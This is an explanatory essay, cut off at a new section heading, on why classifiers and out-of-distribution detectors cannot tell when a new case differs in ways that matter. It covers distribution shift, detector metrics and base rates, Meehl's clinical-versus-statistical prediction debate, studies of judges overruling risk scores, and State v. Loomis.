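# Why a trained classifier cannot know whether a new case differs in ways that matter

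## What a classifier learns from its sample and how a new case can differ

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts messages into wanted and unwanted, and a medical classifier might label an X-ray image "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". To build a classifier, developers collect past cases whose correct answers they know, and an algorithm fits a rule that reproduces those answers as well as it can. The classifier then applies this rule to new cases, each of which differs from the past ones in some respect. Most of these differences are harmless, but some make the answer wrong, and a wrong answer usually has the same form as a right one and often the same confidence. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have long asked whether the program, or a second program attached to it, can detect the harmful differences and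 raise a warning.

### Features, labels and average error

One example of a classifier is a supermarket scale with a camera that proposes a name for the fruit on its plate, which sets the price. The *features*, x, are the data the classifier receives, here the pixels of the photograph and the weight. The *label*, y, is the correct answer, here "banana", "pear", "conventional apple" or "organic apple". The two kinds of apple have different prices. The *training sample* consists of past weighings that staff labelled correctly. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Groningen, writes the classifier as a function f that turns features into a prediction, ŷ = f(x).

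Theory treats the weighings as draws from a probability distribution P(x, y) over pairs of features and labels. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, starts from such a distribution, a loss function that puts a cost on each mistake, and a class of candidate functions from which training selects one. If a wrong name costs 1 and a right one 0, the classifier's average error over the whole distribution, its *true risk*, is

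R(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y).

Nobody can compute this number because nobody knows P. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) pairs it with the *empirical risk*, the average error on a finite sample. If the developers keep n weighings out of training, the share of errors among them estimates R(f) with a standard error of at most 1/(2√n), which is one percentage point for 2,500 weighings.

The estimate applies to tomorrow's fruit only if tomorrow's weighings resemble the ones the developers held back. System developers often assume that all cases, old and new, are independent draws from one distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption". Many results require only *exchangeability*, a weaker condition under which every ordering of the cases has the same probability.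 Exchangeability fails if the shop replaces its lamps in March, because photographs from February and April then look different, and some orderings become more probable than others.

Even when the assumption holds, it supports a claim about an average. Write e(x) for the chance that the answer at a given x is wrong. Then

R(f) = Σ P(x) e(x),

with the sum running over all possible inputs. The held-out weighings pin down the sum and say little about its terms. A scale that errs on 3% of weighings overall may err on 1% of bananas and on 30% of some rare plum.

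### Two cases with the same features

A classifier is a function of the features x, so it gives two cases with the same x the same answer, however large the training sample and whatever the fitting method. The same holds for any warning score s(x) that a detector computes from the features. If an organic and a conventional apple produce the same photograph and the same weight, the scale has to misprice one of them, and the detector has to flag both or neither. Adding randomness to the program does not help, because each output still has the same probability for both apples.

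Hospital data suggest that this happens in practice. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied 2,893 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They sorted the patients into 669 groups with identical values on all nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score for this condition. Within a group, they write, "no function can distinguish" one patient from another. Yet physicians' decisions to hospitalize or discharge tended to correlate with which patients in a group later had an adverse event, so the physicians must have used something outside the nine inputs. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since most groups hold only a handful of patients. When they pooled patients by total score, the correlation held at most score values. That test has more statistical power, but it is weaker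 evidence that physicians used other information, because patients with the same total can differ on the nine inputs.

Even so, the physician may not be the better predictor overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes an expert who observes x and another fact, u, while the algorithm receives only x. This expert can add information that no learning algorithm could extract from x and still make substantially more mistakes than the algorithm.

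Recording more features is an obvious remedy, but it leaves fewer cases with identical features, and soon none. Alur and colleagues remark that even nine coarse inputs leave most patients "almost" unique, and a photograph with a million pixels never recurs exactly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work showing that in spaces with very many dimensions, a new image almost never falls between the training images. They conclude that only the training data themselves are unambiguously *in-distribution*, that is, drawn from the process that produced the sample.

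Every case is unique, so a detector that reported any difference from the training sample would flag every case, which would be correct but useless. A *relevant difference* is a difference between the new case and the training sample that changes the chance that the classifier's answer is right. A customer's sleeve at the edge of the photograph is probably not a relevant difference. Relevance also comes in degrees. When Guérin and colleagues progressively brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step the images became too different from the training sample.

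### Four places where the difference can lie

The recorded features can leave out some relevant differences. For example, an organic apple may have its sticker face down on the plate. The classic example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, is a broken leg, which no prediction table has a column for.

If the apple is turned over so that the camera sees the sticker, the difference is in the input, but the scale may still ignore it. A neural network first converts x into a list of numbers, its *learned representation*, and chooses a label from those. Training leads the network to keep whatever separates the classes in the sample. If few training apples showed their stickers, the network may keep color and outline but drop the sticker. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found a similar loss in a network trained on airplanes, cats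 and trucks, whose representations of dogs largely overlapped those of cats.

Third, the new case may belong to a kind the sample did not contain. If a customer weighs a persimmon on a scale that has no label for it, the scale returns "tomato" or "orange". People make this mistake too. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched the validation pictures of ImageNet-1k, the standard image collection with 1,000 classes, for pictures that belong to none of those classes. They confirmed 655, covering 522 kinds of thing. One showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which the original annotation listed as an electric ray.

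Finally, the relation between input and answer can change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose 90% of the shop's red apples used to be conventional, and the shop then switches to a supplier whose red apples are 60% organic. The apples look the same, so the scale still proposes "conventional apple", but its chance of being right drops from 90% to 40%.

The hidden sticker and the new supplier are closely related. Let u stand for the supplier, which the scale does not record. Then

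P(y | x) = Σ P(u | x) P(y | x, u),

summing over suppliers. When the mix of suppliers changes, the left side changes too, even if each supplier's apples are exactly what they always were. An unrecorded fact that varies from case to case thus becomes, once its frequency moves, a new relation between features and labels.

A detector could therefore catch some of these differences but not others. No score computed from one photograph can reveal the hidden sticker or the change of supplier. To discover the change of supplier, someone has to check the labels of some recent apples. A detector that works from the pixels could catch the visible sticker, but one that works from a representation that omits the sticker could not. Whether a detector could catch the persimmon depends on where the network places it.

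### Covariate, semantic and concept shift

Researchers usually describe these changes at the level of distributions. Any joint distribution factors as

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x),

that is, into the mix of inputs and the odds of each answer given the input. *Distribution shift* is any change between the process behind the training sample and the process behind the new cases, and the factors show where the change sits.

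In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The supermarket's new lamps have the same effect on a smaller scale. For a fixed classifier, pure covariate shift leaves every e(x) unchanged and changes only the weights P(x) in the average. Average error rises when the new conditions put more weight on inputs that the classifier already handled badly. These often include inputs so rare in training that errors on them added almost nothing to the training loss.

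*Semantic shift* means that new cases belong to a class that was not in the training data, as the persimmon does. The network divides a total probability of one among the labels it has, so every label it can output is wrong.

*Concept shift* means that the same input now goes with a different answer, or with different odds, as with the red apples. In Valdenegro-Toro's medical example, a cough with cold-like symptoms is usually not a serious worry, but during the COVID-19 pandemic the same symptoms suggested a coronavirus infection.

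Papers use these names differently. Valdenegro-Toro counts the cough as "label shift", a change in how common each label is, and his "feature shift", otherwise a synonym for covariate shift, also includes new classes. Hodge and colleagues count concept shift as one form of semantic shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between input and answer, whereas *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves it for new classes, the sense used here. Two papers on semantic shift may therefore have tested quite different things.

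A more substantive difficulty arises with inputs that the old process could never have produced. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that a point-by-point comparison of the old and new P(y | x) makes sense only where the two supports overlap, and proposes comparing matched pairs of old and new inputs instead. If the shop installs an infrared camera, there is no old P(y | x) for an infrared picture of a pear. Calling the change a covariate shift assumes that the old rule for naming fruit still applies. That seems safe for pears, but the training sample cannot confirm it, and a hospital with a new scanner would want to check.

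### Noticing, coping and predicting errors

A program can do three things with a foreign case, and papers on the subject often conflate them. It can detect that the case comes from another process, which is *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*. It can answer correctly despite the difference, which is generalization or robustness. Or it can predict that its answer to the case, foreign or not, is wrong, which is failure detection. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, already treated the first and third as separate problems.

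*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) shows how detecting outliers differs from detecting errors. It imagines a classifier that tells apes from bears and is given eight pictures. Two show apes of breeds missing from the training data. "Ape" is still the right answer, and the classifier may well give it. Whether such a picture counts as an outlier is subjective. Other pictures show a meerkat and a house number, for which either answer would be wrong. The classifier also gets some ordinary pictures wrong. The paper's strongest criticism is that the usual test for OOD detectors rewards a detector for letting those errors pass, because the pictures are not out of distribution.

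How much this matters depends on how many errors occur on ordinary cases. Guérin and colleagues measured this by simulating a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every foreign image and accepts every ordinary one, on 27 foreign datasets with two networks each. On datasets of new classes, the easiest situation for such a detector, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments. With covariate shift, it missed more and also rejected many correct answers. The percentage depends on the mix of images in the tests, because when foreign images are rarer, ordinary ones account for a larger share of the errors and the detector misses a larger share.

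Later work supports this distinction. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection were poor at detecting failures. In robotics, where general-purpose robots constantly meet unfamiliar tasks, *SAFE* (2025) argues that such tasks "should not be simply treated as failures". *TrustLoRA* (2025) sets a more sensible target: reject all cases from new classes, reject shifted cases of known classes when the answer is wrong, and accept the correct answers.

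### How to read a detector's score

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input x a score s(x), which is higher the more foreign the input looks, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. One of the two main measures in the literature is *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random foreign case higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When Li and colleagues showed dogs to their network for classifying airplanes, cats and trucks, the AUROC was 0.537.

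*FPR@95* is the share of foreign cases that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ordinary cases pass, so lower is better. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) uses this convention. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) instead treats foreign cases as the positive class, so its figure is the share of ordinary cases wrongly flagged as foreign.

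AUROC and FPR@95 can give rather different impressions of performance. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong image classifier. On pictures of plants from outside ImageNet, the best FPR@95 was 1.2%. On their own 655 images it was 65.0%, meaning about two in three foreign pictures were accepted, even though the best AUROC on those images was 0.842. They picked the best detector for each dataset after seeing the results, which nobody can do in deployment. Vision-language models, which match images against text, did better when the researchers also gave them a list of plausible wrong names generated by a language model, but no combination got below 51%. When the list included the correct names of the foreign objects, the best of these models reached 6.0%. The representation therefore contained the information needed to detect most of these objects, but the detector had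 to be given their names in advance to use it.

Neither figure takes account of how rare foreign cases are. Suppose that a supermarket chain's scales handle 1,000,000 weighings, of which 1,000 involve fruit of an unknown kind, and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary weighings and catches 40% of the foreign ones. The catch rate is realistic for hard cases, given the results above. The detector then raises

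0.05 × 999,000 + 0.40 × 1,000 = 49,950 + 400 = 50,350 flags,

of which 400, or 0.8%, are right. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives the general formula. If π is the share of foreign cases, TPR the share of them that the detector catches and FPR the share of ordinary cases it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct flags is

π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR).

The same paper gives a real example from detecting AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, only 13% of the alerts from its combined detector would be correct, compared with 57% for a single detector with about one-ninth the false-positive rate.

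Even if the fruit detector caught all 1,000 unknown fruits, 98% of its flags would still be false. For half of its flags to be correct at the present catch rate, the chain would have to cut false alarms from 5% of ordinary weighings to 0.04%. This problem is harder to see in laboratory tests because they include a far higher proportion of foreign cases than most shops or hospitals would encounter. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* used one foreign example for every five ordinary ones, and at that ratio 62% of the fruit detector's flags would be correct.

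The 949,650 weighings that raise no flag include 600 unknown fruits, about one in 1,580, compared with one in 1,000 before screening. If the scale also misnames 2% of the fruit it was trained on, that adds 19,980 wrong prices, about twenty times the total number of unknown fruits.

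## A broken leg and other facts the table does not record

Suppose a sociologist's table for predicting who goes to the cinema gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going on any Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knew that would put his chance near zero, but the table doesn't record broken legs, so its figure stays at 90%. Paul Meehl used this example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared formulas with the judgment of experienced people such as psychiatrists and college counselors. Like a modern classifier, his tables took a fixed list of recorded facts, x, and returned the frequency of an outcome among past cases.

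The usual argument for letting people overrule a classifier is that a person who meets Glotz can notice the broken leg, while a program that receives only x cannot. The argument depends on how often people spot real exceptions and how often they see exceptions that are not there.

### Whether past frequencies apply to one person

When Meehl wrote, many psychologists doubted that group frequencies had any bearing on an individual. Gordon Allport had argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, he is certain either to offend again or not to, and someone who knew all the causes at work in his life could say which. "Psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial," Allport wrote. Meehl quoted the passage, and Recht (2025) returns to it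 in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*.

Doctors often told the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, an early advocate of randomized clinical trials, that each patient was unique, so a statistician had nothing to count. Hill answered in 1952 that doctors also choose treatments by what they have seen happen before, whether in two or three patients or in twenty. If patients' uniqueness made counting useless, it would make that experience useless too.

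Allport and Hill were partly talking about different quantities. Let u stand for everything about the delinquent that the file omits. Allport claims that P(y | x, u) is 0 or 1. That is compatible with P(y | x) = 0.8, the probability given the file alone, and nobody at a parole hearing knows all of u.

Meehl agreed with Allport that cases are unique, but his conclusion was closer to Hill's. Clinicians repeatedly judge that "this one is different", so somebody can count how often they are right. Meehl advised ignoring a clinician whose record on those occasions is worse than the table's, and his book closes with the remark that the actuary "will have the final word".

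Forty years later, Meehl returned to the subject with Grove in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). They imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two six-chamber revolvers. One holds five live rounds and the other holds one. The odds matter to the prisoner's choice even though he plays only once, so frequencies should guide a single decision if nothing better is available. The example is easier than most real cases because each revolver has only one set of odds, whereas a patient belongs to many groups with different rates.

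### Burgess's parole table

The oldest comparison that Meehl found came from Illinois. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from three prisons. He used 21 facts about each man, such as his age and type of offense, and gave him a point for every fact that put him in a group with a below-average rate of parole violations. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints the resulting table, which has figures for 1,000 men.

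| Points | Men | Share who violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Two prison psychiatrists had also judged the men. They were right about 85% and 80% of the men they expected to succeed on parole, but only 30% and 51% of those they expected to fail. Comparing the table with the psychiatrists requires a cutoff, a number of points above which the table counts as predicting success, and the result depends on the cutoff. Recht uses ten points, which makes the table right for 86% of predicted successes and 51% of predicted failures, so it equals or beats both psychiatrists on both counts. Meehl's own figures, excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, are 76% and 69%, which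 the table yields with a cutoff of seven points. The psychiatrists then do a little better on successes and much worse on failures. They also left some men in a "doubtful" category, and Burgess did not report how many, while the table classified everyone.

The table was still a weak predictor. Of the 1,000 men, 285 violated parole, so a board that predicted success for everyone would have made 285 mistakes. With a cutoff of seven points, the table made 243, or 15% fewer. Schuessler reports an average reduction of 16% for 22 published parole tables. Burgess also tested the points on the same records he had used to assign them, which tends to make a table look more accurate than it is. Grove and Meehl consider this effect negligible because the sample was large and Burgess did not tune the weights.

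The odds in such tables also went out of date. Illinois sociologists built a larger table in 1938 from earlier parolees, and Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. Men with a given score violated parole less often than the table predicted, by about 13 percent on average. Lloyd Ohlin found the same decline among 8,013 men paroled between 1936 and 1944. The relation between score and outcome had changed, which is called concept shift, and nothing in an individual file could have revealed it. Ohlin could correct the table annually from one year of results, because the number of men who violated parole in their first year had a steady relation to the number who would do so over five years.

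### Clinicians against formulas in 136 studies

Burgess's result was typical. A meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, published in full in 2000 and summarized by Grove and Meehl, collected every study the researchers could find since the 1920s that compared human judgment with a mechanical rule in predicting health or behavior. The outcomes ranged from medical diagnoses to success in job training and bankruptcies. There were 136 studies with 617 comparisons, and the researchers took the median difference within each study as its result. They counted one method as better only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%. Recht puts the cutoff at about five percentage points. The formula did better in 64 studies, the two were roughly even in 64, and the clinicians did better in 8. Those 8 were not concentrated in any field or profession. According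 to Recht, a second meta-analysis, from 2006, found that 52% of 48 predictions favored the statistical method and 10% favored the clinicians.

These results are relevant to the broken leg because in most of the studies the clinicians saw everything that went into the formula and something more, often an interview. The formula never received more information than the clinician did. If unrecorded facts were often decisive, and clinicians were good at recognizing them, the clinicians should have won far more than 8 times.

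Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that Pennsylvania's parole board made 743 final decisions between October 1977 and May 1978 and followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one. The interviewers had met the prisoners and read their files, yet their ratings had almost no predictive value. In the year after release, none of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any outcome that researchers checked. A formula using three recorded facts (type of offense, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is better but still weak.

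Dawes and colleagues mention exceptions, particularly in medicine. In one intensive care unit, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than APACHE-II, a formula that scores how ill a patient is. The specialist may have noticed something at the bedside that the formula lacked. But a later version, APACHE-III, was more accurate than clinical judgment at predicting who would survive to leave the hospital. If doctors notice a fact often enough, it can be added as a column in the next table.

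This remedy does not work for facts that are too rare to estimate. Grove and Meehl concede that this is a real problem. Each may occur in one patient in ten thousand, but there are many of them, and together they could affect a sizable share of patients.

### Why average scoring favors the table

Recht argues that the table's better results follow almost by definition from how researchers score forecasts. His derivation starts with N people. Person i has recorded features xᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. For each person, a forecaster gives a number pᵢ and receives a penalty S(pᵢ, yᵢ), using a formula fixed in advance. The forecaster's score is the average penalty, and lower is better.

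Under Meehl's rules, people with the same features must receive the same prediction, p(x). One can therefore sort the N people into groups with equal x. Let n_x be the number of people in a group and q_x the share of them for whom the event happens. The average penalty becomes

S_avg = Σ (n_x / N) [q_x S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q_x) S(p(x), 0)].

Each bracket contains only its own group's prediction, so the forecaster can minimize the brackets one at a time. The best prediction for a group depends on q_x and on the penalty formula, and on nothing else about the people in it. A common choice is squared error, S(p, y) = (p − y)², also called the Brier score. The bracket then simplifies to

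(p(x) − q_x)² + q_x(1 − q_x),

which is smallest when p(x) = q_x. The best forecast is the outcome rate among cases with the same features. For Glotz it is 0.9, with an average penalty of 0.09. The second term remains however good the forecaster is, because it comes from differences between people whom the features do not distinguish.

Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once everyone agrees to judge predictions by an average, the best method is to count. He objects to treating that agreement as neutral. The person affected by a decision cares more about the individual result than about the average, and doctors and judges often weigh benefits that no score includes. Meehl's contest also requires a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, so it leaves out much of what clinicians do.

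The objection is right about the ideal forecaster, but it explains less of the historical record than Recht suggests. The rates q_x in the derivation belong to the people being judged, and nobody knows them until afterward. A real table uses the rates of earlier people, which may rest on few cases or, as in Illinois, be out of date. A clinician could in principle estimate the current rates better. The derivation also doesn't apply to a clinician who sees an additional fact u, because it requires the same prediction for Glotz with and without a cast. A forecaster who knows u can predict the rate among cases that share both x and u, and their best forecast never has a higher average penalty than the best forecast from x alone. Average scoring by itself therefore favors whoever knows more, so when clinicians knew more and still failed to win, as was usual, the reason lay with the clinicians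 and not the scoring.

But averaging hides rare exceptions. Suppose that Glotz has a broken leg on one Friday in 500. Correcting the forecast on that Friday reduces the penalty from 0.81 to 0, a large improvement for anyone planning to meet him at the cinema. Averaged over all 500 Fridays, the improvement is 0.0016 per Friday, compared with an ordinary average penalty of 0.09. A study of a few hundred predictions would probably not detect the advantage of a clinician who spotted every broken leg and otherwise copied the table.

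### How often an override has to be right

We can turn Meehl's reply to the clinician into a calculation. A friend of Glotz sometimes becomes convinced that Glotz has a broken leg and lowers the forecast from 0.9 to 0.

If the leg is broken, Glotz stays at home. The table's penalty would have been 0.9² = 0.81 and the friend's is 0, so the override gains 0.81. If the leg is fine, Glotz goes with probability 0.9. The table's average penalty is then 0.09 and the friend's is 0.9, so the override costs 0.81 on average. If a share h of the overrides are right, the average gain is

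0.81h − 0.81(1 − h) = 0.81(2h − 1),

which is positive only if h is above one half. The starting figure of 0.9 does not affect this threshold. If the table gives any probability q, a correct change to 0 gains q² and a mistaken one costs q² on average.

How often the friend must be right depends on the penalty formula, as Recht's argument suggests. If the forecasts are just "goes" or "stays" and the score is the share of correct answers, a correct override gains 1 and a mistaken one loses 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the friend has to be right in more than 44% of cases. If one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the threshold can be almost any percentage.

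A friend who is right less than half the time may still know something useful. Suppose that 30% of these alarms are correct. Glotz then goes to the cinema on 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the Fridays on which the friend raises the alarm. Compared with leaving the forecast at 0.9, changing it to 0 raises the average penalty by 0.324, but changing it to 0.63 lowers the penalty by 0.073. The friend's mistake was to treat useful information as certain. One can estimate the 63% as Meehl proposed, by recording the alarms and counting how often Glotz still goes. The alarm then becomes another column in the table. The same holds for a warning from an automatic detector.

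Grove and Meehl explain that the broken leg is an easy case because anyone can verify a cast, and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast does not go out to the cinema. A parole board that decides a prisoner has had a change of heart has much less reason for confidence, because both the change and its implications are uncertain. From studies comparing clinicians with formulas, Grove and Meehl infer that clinicians' exceptions tend to be wrong. Clinician and formula have the same hit rate on the cases where they agree, so if clinicians were usually right in the remaining cases, they would be more accurate overall, but the studies do not find this.

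Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in this inference. Clinicians also disagree with a formula because they weigh the same facts badly, or differently from one day to the next. These disagreements could outnumber and conceal the good exceptions. If so, forbidding people to act on apparent broken legs would make their predictions even worse. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

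### Judges, managers and doctors who overrule a score

In an early test of unrecorded knowledge, Ferris Laune asked several inmates in the 1930s for their hunches about the parole prospects of 150 men they knew personally. He reasoned that prisoners learn things about one another that no file contains. By 1950 researchers could follow up 110 of these men. Schuessler reports that the hunches were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method, and that neither did much better than the overall violation rate.

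Letting people adjust a formula's prediction does not necessarily improve it. Meehl's book describes a study in which 14 counselors forecast the grades of college freshmen. Counselors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula, although the statistical evidence was borderline. Dawes and colleagues cite a few experiments with the same result. In one, the researchers told participants that a simple rule about team standings picked baseball's most valuable player 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often.

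The most detailed field evidence comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States where judges receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges often overrule the recommendation, sometimes to release a defendant and sometimes to detain one. The outcome studied is misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

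This comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The city assigns cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release people whom strict ones would detain, and Angelova and colleagues used those people's outcomes to estimate misconduct rates for everyone below a given risk score. For each judge, they then asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. Fixing the share matters because a judge who detains more people will see less misconduct without being any better at prediction.

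At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10%, who beat the algorithm, had about as much experience as their colleagues and used the recorded facts similarly, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release.

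The results depend on extrapolating from lenient judges and on assuming that misconduct is what judges are supposed to prevent, which is the legal standard in this city. They changed little when the researchers varied the method of extrapolation or the definition of misconduct. But they do not carry over to every court. In a randomized trial of another pretrial risk score, showing the judge the recommendation did not improve decisions about cash bail, and replacing the judge with the score would have made classification worse. The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that judges should defer to algorithms.

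Hiring shows a pattern closer to the one in the bail study. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied companies that gave applicants a job test and let managers overrule it. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary of the 2018 paper, managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires overall. Because this result compares managers, some of their individual exceptions may still have been sound. The medical evidence that Angelova and colleagues review is mixed. Most departures from guidelines for patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

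*Auditing for Human Expertise*, by Rohan Alur, Manish Raghavan and Devavrat Shah, describes a test for whether experts have relevant information beyond the recorded features. The test pairs cases whose recorded features are identical or nearly so. It then swaps the expert's two predictions in randomly chosen pairs, recomputes the expert's total error, and repeats this many times. If the expert used only the recorded features, the swaps should make no systematic difference to the error. If the original predictions nearly always have a lower error than the swapped ones, the expert must have known something that distinguished the paired cases. Where doctors have such knowledge, as the data on gastrointestinal bleeding suggested, a hospital could try to find out what they are noticing and record it.

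### What thousands of recorded facts left out

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, illustrates the limits of recording more facts. It used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organizers supplied nearly 13,000 variables for each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine from sources such as interviews with parents and tests of the child. They asked 160 teams of researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams could use any method, and the organizers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes had been withheld from them.

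The measure was R², which is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables chosen by a sociologist did almost as well. The entries' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so when one team got a family badly wrong, the others usually did too. This suggests that the problem was missing information in the data more than a poor choice of algorithm.

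Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out what was missing. Their 2024 paper divides prediction error into two parts, which correspond to the two terms in the squared-error formula above. One part, (p(x) − q_x)², is error in learning. With thousands of variables and a few thousand families, no two families have the same x, so a model has to estimate q_x from similar families. The other part, q_x(1 − q_x), would remain even with unlimited families. It comes from facts that the surveys did not cover or measured badly, and from events after the last survey.

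Better questionnaires could reduce the first two of these sources, though every added question makes the learning problem harder. But they cannot capture later events. Dawes and colleagues give the example of a parolee who happens to run into old friends during his first days out of jail. This meeting takes place after the board makes its prediction, so neither the table nor the most perceptive interviewer could have taken it into account.

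## State v. Loomis and the risk of one person

A judge in La Crosse, Wisconsin, ruled out probation for Eric Loomis partly because a computer program rated him likely to commit another crime. Loomis appealed, arguing that the prediction was about other people and that he had a right to a sentence based on his own character and conduct. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal, but it restricted how judges may use such programs and required a warning that the scores rest on group data. That warning raises an old problem in probability theory, because each person belongs to many groups with different rates of reoffending.

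### How the judge used the score

Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program Northpointe designed to help corrections departments plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to compare that person with a group of people with similar data. It displays the risks of pretrial misconduct, any new crime and violent crime as three bars on a scale of one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The attached answers recorded 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody from parole.

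The judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk scores. He imposed eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that he could not check the score because Northpointe kept its formula secret, that the score improperly took gender into account, and that group data cannot support an individualized sentence. Northpointe's own guide supported the last point, describing risk assessment as predicting group behavior and "not about prediction at the individual level". Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the score does not reflect. The court expected judges to use the same discretion, and reasoned that a score considered alongside other factors gives them more information about the defendant. It did not examine whether such overrides are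 usually right, and the bail study described earlier gives reason to doubt that they are.

Under the ruling, judges may consider a COMPAS score when looking for low-risk offenders to keep out of prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, or setting conditions of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in the decision about supervision. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate in practice, since a judge who thinks an offender too dangerous for supervision will usually choose prison. Loomis lost because his judge later explained that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

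The court also ordered that sentencing reports with a COMPAS score carry five warnings. First, the weights in the formula are a trade secret. Second, some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk. Third, the comparison sample is national, nobody had yet checked the scores against a Wisconsin population, and the tool needs regular adjustment as populations change. Fourth, Northpointe built COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing. Fifth, the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual".

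The last warning is true, but Hill's answer to the doctors applies to it too. A judge who infers from 12 arrests that a man will probably offend again is also relying on other people's records. The warning about the national sample is more useful because it concerns whether the comparison group resembles the defendant. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court did not even know whether that group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

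### One man in three groups

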